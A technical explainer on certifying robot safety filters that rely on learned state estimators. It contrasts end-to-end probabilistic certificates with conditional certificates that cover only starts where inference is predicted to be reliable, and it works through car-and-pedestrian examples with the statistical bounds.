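# Separating inference failures from controller failures when certifying a system with a learned state estimator and a safety filter

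## The system, its two ways of failing, and what a certificate says

A *safety filter* is a program that sits between a robot's controller and its motors. It checks each action the controller proposes and replaces any that would lead towards an accident. Engineers fit such filters to cars, drones and robot arms so that they can use a controller nobody has proved safe, often a neural network. The filter also needs information about the robot's situation, which on many robots comes from a second program, the *learned state estimator* (also called the inference module). This trained or probabilistic module turns observations into an estimate of the state of the world.

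Certifying such a system means either bounding how often it will fail or proving that it cannot fail under stated conditions, before anyone relies on it. A crash in testing can happen either because the estimator gave the filter a wrong state estimate or because the filter failed despite a correct one. A test that only counts crashes does not distinguish between these causes, and the resulting certificate can rule out a lot of operation that was safe.

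### The loop

Take a car approaching a person who stands at the roadside and may or may not cross. Five parts act in a circle, many times a second:

1. Sensors produce an observation, written y.
2. The estimator turns y into a state x (the positions and speeds of car and person) and a *belief* b, the probabilities the car assigns to things no sensor shows, such as whether the person means to cross.
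3. The task controller, whose only job is to get the car to its destination, proposes an action.
4. The safety filter passes the proposal on or replaces it. The action that comes out is u.
5. Car and person move. The next state is f(x, u, d), where f is a model of the physics and d is whatever the person does.

The letter d stands for *disturbance*, the control engineering term for anything that acts on the system from outside. Wind and tyre slip are also disturbances, but the person matters most here.

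It is hard to tell which component caused a failure because the loop is closed. The car's action changes what the person does and what the sensors pick up next, so an estimation error at one moment can lead, two seconds later, to a state in which the filter has no good options left.

### Failure set, safety value and filter

The *failure set* contains the states the system must never enter, such as a collision or a car off the road. A margin function g(x) is negative inside the failure set and zero or positive elsewhere. A filter that used only g would act too late. Suppose the car travels at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. It can stop in time if the person steps out 12 metres ahead. If the person steps out 8 metres ahead, the margin is still 8 metres, but the car will hit them at about 4.5 metres per second (assuming it cannot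 swerve). *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control, because actions that break no rule now can lead to states from which nothing can prevent a later catastrophe.

The *safety value* V(x) repairs this by looking ahead. It is the smallest margin the system will ever reach from x if the filter acts as well as it can and everything else acts as badly as it can. In discrete time it satisfies the Isaacs equation, which Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, writes (in slightly different notation) as

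V(x) = min { g(x), max over u of min over d of V( f(x, u, d) ) }.

For each action u the car might take, the inner part of the equation finds the person's response d that leads to the worst next state, then selects the u whose worst case is least bad. The outer minimum compares that future with the present margin g(x), because a good future cannot undo a crash that is happening now. V appears on both sides, so the equation has to be solved for the whole function at once. The order of the two choices is also pessimistic, because the person chooses after the car does. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) describes the same analysis as a zero-sum game between a safety-oriented agent and an adversary. The general method is called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

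In the braking example, V is 2 metres when the person is 12 metres away and negative when they are 8 metres away. The car can stay safe whatever the person does if V is zero or more. If V is negative, the person's worst behaviour would make a collision unavoidable, though the car may still avoid one if they behave differently. The *safe set* is the set of all states with V(x) ≥ δ, where the designer chooses δ. If V were exact, δ = 0 would give the largest possible safe set. Designers raise δ above zero as a buffer when they do not fully trust V, and each increase shrinks the region in which the robot may operate.

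*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety filter into a fallback policy that keeps the system in the safe set, a monitor that checks each proposed action, and an intervention scheme that overrides the actions the monitor rejects. The simplest scheme is a switch. The monitor computes the state that the proposed action would lead to. If V at that state is at least δ, the action passes; otherwise the fallback takes over. In principle this interferes as little as possible, but the motion can become jerky when the task controller keeps driving the system toward the boundary. Another scheme solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the permitted action closest to the proposed one. With either scheme, the filter keeps the system safe indefinitely if the system starts inside the set in which the fallback can keep it, the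 monitor rejects every action that leads out of that set, and the fallback's own actions always pass.

All of this requires computing V. Hu puts the practical limit for solving the Isaacs equation on a grid at about seven state variables. Beyond that, engineers train one neural network to approximate V and another to act as the fallback. A learned V can be wrong, which is dangerous when it is positive at a state that has no escape.

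### Putting the belief into the state

The game's pessimism makes the system too cautious. A car that must guard against every person on every kerb stepping out at the worst moment will drive very slowly through town, even though most of those people will stay on the kerb and the car's estimator may have good evidence of this.

*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to use that evidence, which later papers call the *belief-space safety filter*. In its running example, a car does not know whether the person crossing the road is on foot or on a Segway. Each hypothesis θ has a known set of actions that are possible if it is true. A pedestrian's velocity along the direction of crossing lies between −2 and 2 metres per second, and a Segway rider's between −8 and 0. Both have a sideways speed of at most 0.75 metres per second.

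The first step is to enlarge the state to z = (x, b), which combines the physical state x with the belief b, and have the filter work on z. Under the dynamics F of z, x changes according to physics and b changes according to the estimator's update rule. In the simplest version, that rule is Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the action just observed under that hypothesis.

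The second step shrinks the set of actions against which the filter has to guard. Let τ be a probability threshold, say 0.2. The *inferred set* D(z) collects the actions possible under every hypothesis whose current probability is at least τ and leaves out those possible only under hypotheses below it. The equation becomes

V(z) = min { g(x), max over u of min over d in D(z) of V( F(z, u, d) ) }.

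The only two changes are that the adversary must now choose from D(z) and that the game runs over beliefs as well as positions. If the probability assigned to "Segway" falls to 0.1, the filter stops planning for someone who covers 8 metres in a second.

If later observations push a hypothesis's probability back above the threshold τ, its actions rejoin the inferred set at once. The safety value already accounts for this possibility because F includes how the belief changes. It therefore reflects roughly how quickly the system would correct a wrong belief. The filter can also choose actions that speed up the correction. In one simulated run that Hu and colleagues describe, the person alternated between pedestrian-like and Segway-like movements to hide which they were. The car turned left, which induced the person to make a movement that revealed they were a pedestrian, and then turned right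 and passed in front of them.

The researchers compared filters on a small version of the scenario, with five state variables, where they could solve the equation accurately on a grid. In 1,000 simulated runs, a fully pessimistic filter never failed and took 6.27 seconds on average to complete the task. A filter that considered only the most probable hypothesis took 4.49 seconds but failed in 11% of runs. The belief-space filter took 4.73 seconds and never failed. A fourth method also dropped hypotheses below the threshold, but it did not plan for how its belief would change, and it failed in 3.1% of runs. The belief-space filter therefore kept most of the second filter's time savings without any loss of safety, as long as one assumption held.

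### The inference hypothesis

That assumption, the *inference hypothesis*, is that the other agent's real action always lies in the inferred set D(z). This means the agent never does something that only a discarded hypothesis could explain. If the assumption holds and V solves the equation exactly, Hu and colleagues prove that the filter keeps the system safe from every starting state in the safe set, whatever actions the other agent chooses from D(z).

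The hypothesis requires only that the car's belief not rule out what the person does next. The belief itself can be wrong. A pedestrian could also move at −1 metre per second, so if a Segway rider does so, the hypothesis holds even if the car has wrongly settled on "pedestrian". An estimator that never settled on an answer would always satisfy the hypothesis, but it would make the filter as conservative as the pessimistic one.

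The threshold τ sets how much the filter relies on the estimator. At τ = 0, the filter guards against every possibility. A high τ makes it less cautious and can leave it guarding against nothing. With nine equally likely destinations, for example, each has a probability of 0.11, so a threshold of 0.2 would discard all nine. Hu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold from the estimator's performance on a large dataset, and they list the need to set it carefully as a limitation of their method.

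The hypothesis fails in practice. Hu names delayed inference as one cause. When the person changes their mind, the belief needs several observations to catch up. Badly chosen action sets or thresholds are another cause. A deceptive opponent can also manipulate the belief directly by moving so ambiguously that the car cannot tell the hypotheses apart until late.

### Four outcomes

An *inference failure* occurs when the estimate or belief rules out what is really the case, so the filter plans against the wrong possibilities. For the belief-space filter, this means an action outside D(z). A *controller failure* occurs when the system becomes unsafe although the estimate met the filter's assumptions. Inference can hold or fail in a run, and the run can stay safe or become unsafe, which gives four combinations. Hu reports that, of 20,000 simulated runs of the full car-and-pedestrian scenario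 with its 18 state variables, 475 had an inference failure, 338 of those were unsafe, and 438 runs were unsafe in all. The other counts follow by subtraction.

| | Run stays safe | Run becomes unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Inference right throughout** | The intended case: 19,425 runs | Controller failure: 100 runs |
| **Inference wrong at some point** | Harmless inference failure: 137 runs | Accident with an inference failure: 338 runs |

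When a wrong estimate does no harm, it is often because there is time to correct it. If a person steps out unexpectedly when the car is 60 metres away, the belief can recover long before the filter needs to act. The unexpected action may also be less dangerous than the ones the filter accounted for. If a supposed pedestrian moves away from the car's path at Segway speed, this violates the pedestrian hypothesis but makes the car safer. Sometimes the right response is also the same under every hypothesis, as when the car should brake whether the person is walking or riding a Segway.

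The harm a wrong belief does depends heavily on whether someone is trying to exploit it. In the five-variable scenario, Hu and colleagues let the simulated person take actions from hypotheses to which the car gave a probability as low as 0.05, below the threshold of 0.2, and the failure rate rose from zero to only 3.3%. In the 18-variable version, they trained an adversary to exploit the car. The failure rate was 5.7% when they restricted the adversary's actions to the inferred set and 36.4% when they did not.

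The estimator cannot have caused any of the accidents in the 5.7%, because the simulator itself enforced the inference hypothesis in those runs. With the hypothesis in force, the same method never failed in the small scenario. The main difference was that 18 variables are too many for a grid, so a neural network had to approximate the exact safety value. Some of the randomly drawn starts may have led to an accident under any controller, so the network may not account for all of the 5.7%. Outside a simulator, a system can also end up in the top right cell of the table because the real car brakes worse than the model f predicts, or because a disturbance exceeds the bound the designer assumed.

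The 338 runs in the bottom right cell had both an inference failure and an accident, but the table does not establish that the inference failure caused the accident. In some of these runs the learned safety value may also have been wrong, and the car might have crashed even with a perfect belief.

### Calibrating on held-out data

Neither the learned estimator nor the learned safety value comes with a proof, so certificates for these systems are usually based on data. The standard tool is *conformal calibration*, which uses held-out cases to set a threshold or bound whose probability of failing on a comparable new case is at most a chosen level.

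Suppose engineers test the estimator on nine drives that were not used in training and find that it misplaces the person by 12, 31, 8, 22, 17, 40, 5, 26 and 19 centimetres. If a tenth drive is comparable with these nine, each of the ten errors is equally likely to be the largest. The new error therefore has a 1 in 10 chance of being the largest, so a bound of 40 centimetres fails with probability 10%. This holds whatever the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the estimator. A bad estimator would have produced larger errors and hence a larger bound.

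Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) describe the general method in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. The method is to define a score that is larger when things go worse, compute it on n held-out cases, and sort the results in increasing order. For a failure probability α, the bound is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The formula uses n + 1 because the new case is ranked along with the held-out ones. With nine drives and α = 0.1, the bound is the ninth score, which is the 40 centimetres in the example. With α = 0.05, it would be the tenth score, which does not exist, so nine drives cannot support a claim with a 5% failure probability.

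"Comparable" here means *exchangeable*. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of random quantities as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but the ranking argument doesn't require independence. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (Kuchibhotla, 2020) gives the example of quantities that are each the sum of an individual random part and one random part common to all. Similarly, the errors from ten drives with the same slightly bent camera are dependent, since the bend affects them all, but the ranking argument still works. It stops working if the tenth drive uses a different camera, or takes place at night after nine by day.

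Certifying a whole robot requires ranking whole runs. The moments within a run can't be ranked for this purpose, because they come in order and each depends on the one before. Hu scores each run by its smallest margin g between start and finish, and counts the run as unsafe if the score is negative. A negative score doesn't show whether the belief or the safety value was at fault.

The guarantee is also what Angelopoulos and Bates call *marginal*, meaning that the probability is averaged over the random choice of both the held-out cases and the new one. A bound that holds in 90% of cases overall may hold in all of the easiest 90% and none of the hardest 10%. This pattern is realistic for a robot whose estimator fails mainly in certain situations.

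### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

Hu and colleagues' theorem gives a *worst-case* guarantee that the system will never fail, however long it runs, against any opponent who stays within the inferred set. The guarantee requires an exact safety value and an inference hypothesis that always holds, and the theorem doesn't estimate how often either condition fails in practice. A perception contract involves the same kind of trade-off for measurement errors. It is a stated bound on estimation error under which engineers can prove the control loop safe.

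A *probabilistic* guarantee instead allows for errors in the belief and the learned value, and permits accidents up to a bounded rate. It holds only for runs like those in the calibration data. In Hu's case, those are runs of limited length against one particular opponent, a simulated person trained to cause trouble. Hu also has to assume that the actions of the robot and the other agent do not alter the distribution of runs. Hu calls this a standard assumption but acknowledges that it may fail when the robot's filtered actions substantially influence how people behave. This is a major limitation for a car among pedestrians, who react to what cars do.

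Hu defends using a single opponent on the grounds that gentler people should cause no more accidents than a trained adversary. This expectation is based on experience, not a theorem, but the earlier paper offers some support. In that paper, the belief-space filter failed in 36.4% of runs against the unrestricted adversary and in 0.5% against a simulated person who walked slightly unsteadily towards a goal.

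## Statistical theory: what an end-to-end certificate proves and why it can be too cautious

An *end-to-end certificate* is a bound on the probability that the estimator and filter together fail, over all starts in the safe set. Lin and Bansal (2023) developed the usual procedure in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* to determine how far to trust a neural network that approximates the safety value. Their systems had perfect state information. Hu later applied the procedure to the belief-space filter by running the estimator inside the simulation, so the bound also accounts for the estimator's errors.

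### From simulated runs to a bound

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the level δ, which fixes the safe set.
2. Draw N starting states independently from the safe set. There is no formula for the set's shape, so in practice one draws states from the whole state space and keeps those whose learned safety value reaches δ.
3. Simulate the system from each start up to a time limit, which was 10 seconds in Hu's car experiment.
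4. Count k, the number of runs that entered the failure set.
5. Find the smallest ε that satisfies the inequality below.

sum over i from 0 to k of C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ β

C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i runs out of N. The left-hand side is the binomial probability of seeing k or fewer failures in N runs if each run fails with probability ε. The inequality excludes failure rates that would make the observed record too unlikely. Suppose all 1,000 runs stay safe. If the true failure rate were 1%, the probability of this would be about 4 in 100,000. At a rate of 1.14%, it drops to 1 in 100,000. With β set at 0.00001, a designer can therefore exclude any rate above 1.14%, but not a rate of 1%.

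ε is an upper bound on the share of starts in the safe set from which the system fails, and β is the risk that a lucky sample produced a false bound. If 100,000 teams each ran the procedure with β = 0.00001, on average at most one would get a false bound. The other teams' robots could still fail, at rates up to their ε.

When k = 0, the inequality reduces to (1 − ε)^N ≤ β, which gives

ε = 1 − β^(1/N), or roughly ln(1/β) / N.

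For β = 0.00001, ln(1/β) is about 11.5, so 1,000 clean runs certify a failure rate of 1.14% and 20,000 certify about 0.06%. Halving ε takes twice as many runs. Reducing β takes far fewer extra runs, because β enters only through its logarithm. Lin and Bansal set β at 10^−16, which makes ε only 3.2 times as large as it would be at β = 0.00001 with the same number of runs.

Failures in the sample raise the bound, as these figures for N = 20,000 and β = 0.00001 show. The last row is Hu's result for the car and pedestrian at δ = 0.1.

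| Unsafe runs | Observed failure rate | Certified failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.06% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 0.16% |
| 438 | 2.19% | 2.66% |

Lin and Bansal's earlier method, in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022), could certify a safe set only if sampling found no failures in it. If even one failing initial state had a high learned value, the designer had to raise δ above that value and exclude every state with a lower value. The method also needed 75,683 runs to certify a failure rate of 0.1% at β = 10^−16, where the binomial formula needs about 36,800. The newer method allows some failures and adjusts ε to match. In a simulation of three cars avoiding one another, this enlarged the certified safe volume from 0.56 to 0.81. Lin and Bansal describe the accompanying loss of safety, from 99.999% to 99.974%, as small, but it is a 26-fold increase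 in the permitted failure rate. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious a failure would be.

If the engineers draw initial states uniformly from the state space, ε is an average over that space, and everyday traffic may produce a very different mix of states.

The designer must also fix δ before drawing the runs that certify it. Trying 20 levels on 20 samples and reporting the best result gives 20 chances of a good result by luck. The designer can correct for this by testing each level at β/20, which raises the certified rate for 20,000 clean runs from 0.058% to 0.073%. Alternatively, the designer can choose the level on one batch of runs and certify it on a fresh one. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) face this problem in *From Global to Local*. Their method proposes a ball of starting states, shrinks it whenever a simulated run from inside it fails, and stops when a whole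 batch succeeds. They treat the earlier rounds as construction, base the certificate on the final fresh batch, and leave a guarantee for the complete procedure to future work.

### Two kinds of run in one failure rate

The bound applies to the overall failure rate R, which can be split according to whether inference held during the run:

R = (1 − q) × r_good + q × r_bad

Here q is the share of starts whose runs contain an inference failure. Among runs without an inference failure, a share r_good become unsafe, and these are the controller failures. Among runs with an inference failure, a share r_bad become unsafe, whatever the exact cause. All three can change with δ.

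The count k gives information only about R, not about the split. The split matters when R is too high, because making the safety value more accurate cannot by itself bring R below q × r_bad. If inference fails in 2% of runs and half of those end in a crash, R will be at least 1% even if the filter never fails when inference is correct.

### What raising δ does

Suppose R is above the required level. Once the estimator, the safety value and the filter are built, only δ can still be adjusted in the end-to-end procedure. Raising δ removes the starts with the lowest safety values. Whether this helps depends on where the failures are.

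In an invented example, 10,000 starts are divided equally into five bands by safety value. Inference fails in 2% of the starts in each band, and half of those runs crash. When inference is correct, crashes happen only at low safety values, where the network's errors matter most.

| Safety value of the start | Starts | Crashes with an inference failure | Crashes with correct inference | Failure rate if δ is the bottom of this band |
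|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 m | 2,000 | 20 | 40 | 1.50% |
| 1 to 2 m | 2,000 | 20 | 10 | 1.13% |
| 2 to 3 m | 2,000 | 20 | 0 | 1.00% |
| 3 to 4 m | 2,000 | 20 | 0 | 1.00% |
| Above 4 m | 2,000 | 20 | 0 | 1.00% |

Raising δ from 0 to 2 metres removes all 50 controller failures. Raising it further doesn't lower the failure rate, because each band removed contains the same share of inference failures as the bands that remain. No level in the table would meet a required failure rate of 0.5%. Raising δ to 4 metres discards 8,000 starts, 7,870 of them safe, and still leaves a failure rate of 1%.

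By comparison, removing the 200 starts at which inference fails would leave 9,800 starts and 50 crashes, a rate of 0.51%. Removing them with δ at 1 metre would leave 7,840 starts and 10 crashes, a rate of 0.13%. Nobody can predict those 200 starts perfectly, but even an imperfect prediction could do better than δ here, and the conditional certificate relies on such a prediction.

Raising δ lowers the failure rate exactly when the discarded starts fail more often than those that remain. In the example, 3% of starts in the lowest band fail, compared with 1.13% of the rest, so discarding that band lowers the failure rate. This is the case δ is meant for. If the network's estimated margin is never more than half a metre above the margin its fallback policy actually achieves, setting δ to half a metre removes every failure caused by overestimation.

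Raising δ can also reduce accidents that follow a wrong belief, because a start with a high safety value often leaves time for the belief to recover. In the formula, r_bad then falls as δ rises, even if q stays the same. Hu's results suggest some effect of this kind. When Hu raised δ from 0.1 to 0.7, the certified failure rate fell from 2.66% to 1.3%. Fewer controller failures can't explain the whole drop, because accidents with an inference failure alone made up 1.69% of runs at δ = 0.1, so their share must have fallen too.

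Hu writes that the standard method can reach a desired safety level only by shrinking the safe set "uniformly", including in regions where the robot could have operated safely. The claim about losing safe regions is more accurate than the claim that the shrinking is uniform. Raising δ removes the starting states with the lowest safety values first, so it removes risky starts only to the extent that they have low values. How precisely it targets them depends on the system, and in the worst case it is useless.

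Smith and colleagues report a similar problem in systems without an estimator. Verification over the entire state space is sensitive to outliers, and the resulting region leaves out some safe states. They sample more densely near the boundary of the certified region and add back the small areas that pass. This recovers safe starting states by their location, without identifying what caused the failures elsewhere.

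### Why the safety value leaves out inference failures

δ handles wrong beliefs poorly because the belief-space safety value assumes that the inference hypothesis holds. When Hu and colleagues trained a network to approximate this value, their simulator enforced the hypothesis by projecting any opponent action outside the inferred set D(z) back onto the set. The training data therefore contained no inference failures, though it did include opponents who misled the car with actions inside D(z), so the value accounts for deception only of that kind.

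The omission can change the sign of the safety value. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and is 9 metres short of a line along which a person, now standing 4 metres to the side of the car's path, may cross. As in the earlier braking example, the car needs 10 metres to stop and cannot swerve, so it will reach the line. A pedestrian moving at 2 metres per second would take 2 seconds to get into the car's path, and by then a car 4.5 metres long will have passed if it keeps its speed. A Segway rider moving at 8 metres per second could get there in half a second.

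If the belief has ruled out the Segway, and nothing a pedestrian could do would bring that hypothesis back in time, the safety value is positive, even though there may be no escape if the person is in fact on a Segway. Raising δ requires a larger margin, but only against someone on foot. A confident wrong belief can even raise the safety value, because it removes the most dangerous actions from the game. If enough inference failures were of this type, they would be concentrated at high safety values, and raising δ would increase their share.

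Ordinary reachability analysis has the same gap for errors in position and speed. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) note in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that the standard formulation gives the controller the true state. Treating the estimation error as one more disturbance, like wind, doesn't close the gap, because the controller in the standard game still picks its action knowing the true state, while a real controller has only the estimate. Restricting the controller to the estimate changes the structure of the game.

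The end-to-end certificate's bound on R is still valid for the starts it covers, because the simulated runs use the real estimator and so include its failures. But those starts are chosen using a safety value computed without inference failures.

That suggests another remedy besides δ, correcting the value itself. Lin and Bansal do this for network errors by simulating many starts, recording the smallest margin in each run, and retraining the network to predict it. Underestimates get a thousandth of the weight of overestimates, which are the dangerous errors. At a required safety level of 99.99%, the safe volume grew from 0.782 to 0.8 in the three-car problem and from 0.334 to 0.366 in a rocket-landing problem. In a harder version of the landing problem, with areas the rocket must not enter, no level of the original value reached 99.99%, but after retraining a safe volume of 0.19 did.

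With a learned estimator in the simulation, the same retraining could lower the safety value wherever wrong beliefs tend to cause crashes. The designer could then use δ to remove those starts without labeling any run as an inference failure. This would work only to the extent that the starting state and belief predict these crashes, but a conditional certificate has the same limit. Hu compares the conditional certificate with an end-to-end certificate on the original value, not on a retrained one. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the excess caution comes from counting all failures together and how much comes from the value that shapes the safe set.

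### The case for certifying the whole loop

An end-to-end certificate is blunt, but it requires only a definition of an accident. A certificate that treats inference separately also requires a definition of an inference failure, which is hard to write well. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for perception in automated driving, points out that failing to detect a vehicle may be hazardous when the vehicle is close and harmless when it is far away. It therefore uses patterns of error, such as missing an object within 20 metres, or doing so in at least 30% of the moments of a drive. Someone has to choose these thresholds and then argue that errors outside the pattern are harmless.

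Experiments with a simulated taxiing aircraft show that a simple error threshold can perform badly. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) used a simulated Cessna that steers by a camera on its wing. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading from each image, and a simple controller turns the estimate into a steering command. The researchers compared the starting positions at which the estimation error exceeded a threshold with those from which reachability analysis predicted that the aircraft would leave the runway.

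The two sets differed in both directions. The aircraft stayed on the runway from some positions with a large error, probably because the rest of the loop corrected for it. It left the runway from others with a small error, as the consequences built up. Raising or lowering the threshold did not make the sets match. An end-to-end test classifies both cases correctly without a threshold, because it records only whether the aircraft stayed on the runway.

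Errors also differ in how much damage they do once the controller acts on them, which a test of the estimator alone cannot measure. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) trained a perception system for an aircraft that must detect and avoid others by camera, weighting each perception error by its effect on the safety of the complete system. Collision risk fell by 37% compared with a baseline system. This evidence concerns design rather than certificates, but it supports the same point that average estimation accuracy can be a poor guide to the safety of the loop.

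Splitting the certificate can also make it too cautious. The separate results have to be combined into a claim about the whole system, and the simplest valid way is to add the failure probabilities. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) gives a rule for combining calibration certificates this way when engineers must divide a total risk among several outputs, constraints or time steps. Adding overstates the risk for a robot because it counts every inference failure as an accident. In Hu's sample, it would give 575 failures (475 runs with an inference failure plus 100 controller failures), although only 438 runs were unsafe.

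Finally, the end-to-end certificate describes the combination of estimator, filter and task controller that will run, including any interactions that nobody thought to model. For the same reason, maintaining it takes a lot of simulation. If the engineers retrain the estimator, its beliefs change, the filter intervenes at different moments, and the old sample no longer represents the system. They have to simulate another 20,000 runs, even if the filter hasn't changed.

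## Statistical theory: what changes when the certificate assumes reliable inference

Hu's alternative to the end-to-end certificate keeps the same estimator, filter and binomial bound, and changes only the starts that the certificate covers. The *Joint Inference-Safety Test* samples only starts where a separate program predicts that inference will work, and the robot uses the certified filter only from such starts. The result is a *conditional certificate*.

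### The test and its theorem

The *inference score* h(z) predicts whether inference will be reliable from the starting state and belief z. A score of zero or more means that it should be. In Hu's car experiment, h is a classifier that outputs 1 if it predicts that the person's actions will stay inside the inferred set D(z) for the whole run, and −1 otherwise. The score could also come from the confidence values that many motion predictors already produce with their forecasts.

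The *trusted inference region* contains every z with V(z) ≥ δ and h(z) ≥ 0. Certification follows the end-to-end procedure, except that the designer also fixes h beforehand and draws the N starting points from this region. The count k still includes every run that enters the failure set, whether or not inference stayed reliable, and ε is computed from k with the same binomial inequality.

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the sample,

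P( the run from z becomes unsafe | V(z) ≥ δ and h(z) ≥ 0 ) ≤ ε.

The proof ranks the runs by their smallest margin. Suppose k of the N runs are unsafe. A new run from the region is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. In N − k of those places, it has a larger margin than some safe run and so is also safe. The new run is therefore safe with probability at least (N − k)/(N + 1), averaged over samples. To turn this average into a statement with confidence 1 − β, Hu uses a standard result that the share of new runs ranking above a given place varies from sample to sample according to a Beta distribution, here with parameters N − k and k + 1. The probability that this share falls below 1 − ε equals the binomial sum, so the theorem follows when the sum is at most β.

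This sketch treats k as known in advance, although k comes from the same runs. The conclusion still holds, because the binomial argument for the end-to-end certificate requires only independent starts and a β chosen beforehand. That argument works for any fixed set of starts.

In deployment, the robot computes V and h once, at the beginning of an interaction. If both pass, the filter operates normally until the time limit. If either fails, Hu lets the system either reject the start, which in assisted driving means handing control back to the human driver, or switch to a more cautious filter with its own certificate for that start. Hu calls the accepted runs "provably safe", which is too strong because the theorem allows accidents from a share ε of the accepted starts.

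### What the probability is conditional on

The condition is a prediction about the start of a run, so a run still counts if inference later fails. In Hu's 20,000 runs from the trusted inference region, 107 became unsafe, and inference had failed in 101 of those. Counting all 107 gives a certified failure rate of 0.79%. If Hu had excluded every run with an inference failure, six unsafe runs would have remained and the formula would have given about 0.12%. A robot could not use that figure, because nobody can identify the runs it describes until they are over.

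Because misjudged runs count as failures, a poor score cannot make the certificate false. The invented example from the previous section has 10,000 starts. Inference fails at 200 of them, and 100 of those crash. Another 50 starts crash with correct inference. Suppose three different scores each reject 400 starts, and the crashes are spread evenly within each kind of start.

| What the score rejects | Crashes among the 9,600 accepted starts | Failure rate |
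|---|---|---|
| 160 of the 200 inference failures and 240 other starts | 69 | 0.72% |
| 400 starts at random | 144 | 1.50% |
| 400 starts at which inference works | 148 | 1.54% |

The test would sample from whichever region the score defines and return a bound slightly above the rate in the last column. With either of the two bad scores, the designer gets a high ε and has excluded 4% of starts for no benefit. To reach a lower failure rate, the designer must then raise δ, which excludes more starts.

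The theorem requires only that the designer fix h in advance, so h need not predict inference failures. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), which studies language models that may decline to answer, restates a result it traces to Chow (1970): among all rules that keep the average risk of accepted cases below a limit, the one that rejects the fewest cases rejects those with the highest expected risk. For a robot, where the risk is an accident, a score trained to predict accidents would avoid needless rejections for harmless inference failures, which were 137 of the 475 in Hu's end-to-end sample. It could also reject starts at which the learned safety value is wrong.

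By that standard, predicting inference failures is indirect. Hu recommends choosing h independently of the filter, to assess only the estimator. This is practical because a confidence value may already be available and engineers can use the score to see which component needs work. In principle, the score could also remain valid after the filter changes. But Hu's training labels come from simulated runs in which the car's driving affects what the person does, so a new filter may change which starts lead to inference failures. Hu does not compare the inference score with one trained on accidents.

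### The total risk

The certificate leaves out the rejected starts, but people can be hurt there too. Let r be the share of all starts that the system rejects, and f the share of rejected starts from which the fallback has an accident. Then

total risk ≤ r × f + (1 − r) × ε.

Here r includes starts with a safety value V below δ as well as those with a negative inference score. The formula also applies to an end-to-end certificate, because a system certified end to end still needs some response when V is below δ.

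Suppose both certificates guarantee ε = 1%, but the conditional one rejects 5% of starts and the end-to-end one rejects 25% because it needs a much higher δ to reach the same ε.

| Fallback | Its failure rate f | Total risk, 5% rejected | Total risk, 25% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.1% | 0.96% | 0.78% |
| Bad | 20% | 1.95% | 5.75% |
| None | 100% | 5.95% | 25.75% |

With the good fallback, the end-to-end system has the lower total risk. The fallback fails less often than the certified filter is allowed to, so each extra rejection lowers the risk. The conditional certificate is more efficient in this case, because it lets the robot use its faster filter from 95% of starts instead of 75%. With the bad fallback, the conditional certificate is safer and more permissive.

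The last row assumes that every rejected start ends in an accident, which is the only safe assumption if nobody has measured f. This is far too pessimistic for a warehouse robot that can stay parked until the people have gone, but refusing to operate is not a safe option for a car already moving at 10 metres per second.

Using the same f for both systems favours the conditional certificate, because the same fallback would probably fail more often on that certificate's 5% of starts than on the other system's 25%. The 5% are mostly difficult starts, while the 25% include many that were already safe.

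The designer might also leave the ordinary filter running after a rejection, perhaps with a warning light. Then f is the filter's failure rate on the rejected starts, and the total risk is the same as without a certificate. If the filter fails on 30% of the rejected starts and 1% of the others, the total risk is 2.45%. The conditional certificate makes the system safer only if the designer adds a fallback that fails on fewer than 30% of the rejected starts.

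Evidence for all three quantities must come from the same distribution of starts. Estimating r takes little computation, since it only requires evaluating V and h on random draws. Bounding f takes about as much simulation as bounding ε, because it requires running the fallback many times from rejected starts. If each quantity gets its own bound, the probability that at least one bound is false can be as high as the sum of their individual error probabilities.

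The formula also shows how much a system must reject. Let μ be the average risk without any rejection, α the required risk on accepted starts, and M the highest risk of any start, as far as the score can tell starts apart. Each rejected start can account for at most M, so μ ≤ r × M + (1 − r) × α. This rearranges to

r ≥ (μ − α) / (M − α),

which is the lower limit that *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* gives. In the invented example, μ is 1.5%, and the starts with inference failures crash half the time, so M is 50%. Reaching 0.51% requires rejecting at least 2% of starts. A perfect inference score does exactly that, rejecting the 200 bad starts and no others. Any real score has to reject more.

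A system can achieve a low ε by accepting hardly any cases, so Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, bound three quantities from one sample: the risk on accepted cases, the share accepted, and a utility that credits accepted cases and subtracts a fixed penalty for each abstention. If no setting meets the requirements, their procedure reports that the problem is infeasible. They tested it on image recognition. On one segmentation dataset it certified an acceptance share 22 percentage points higher than a standard method could, but on another the standard method did better. They assume that the penalty for abstaining is known, whereas in the robot's case it depends on f.

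### An average over the region

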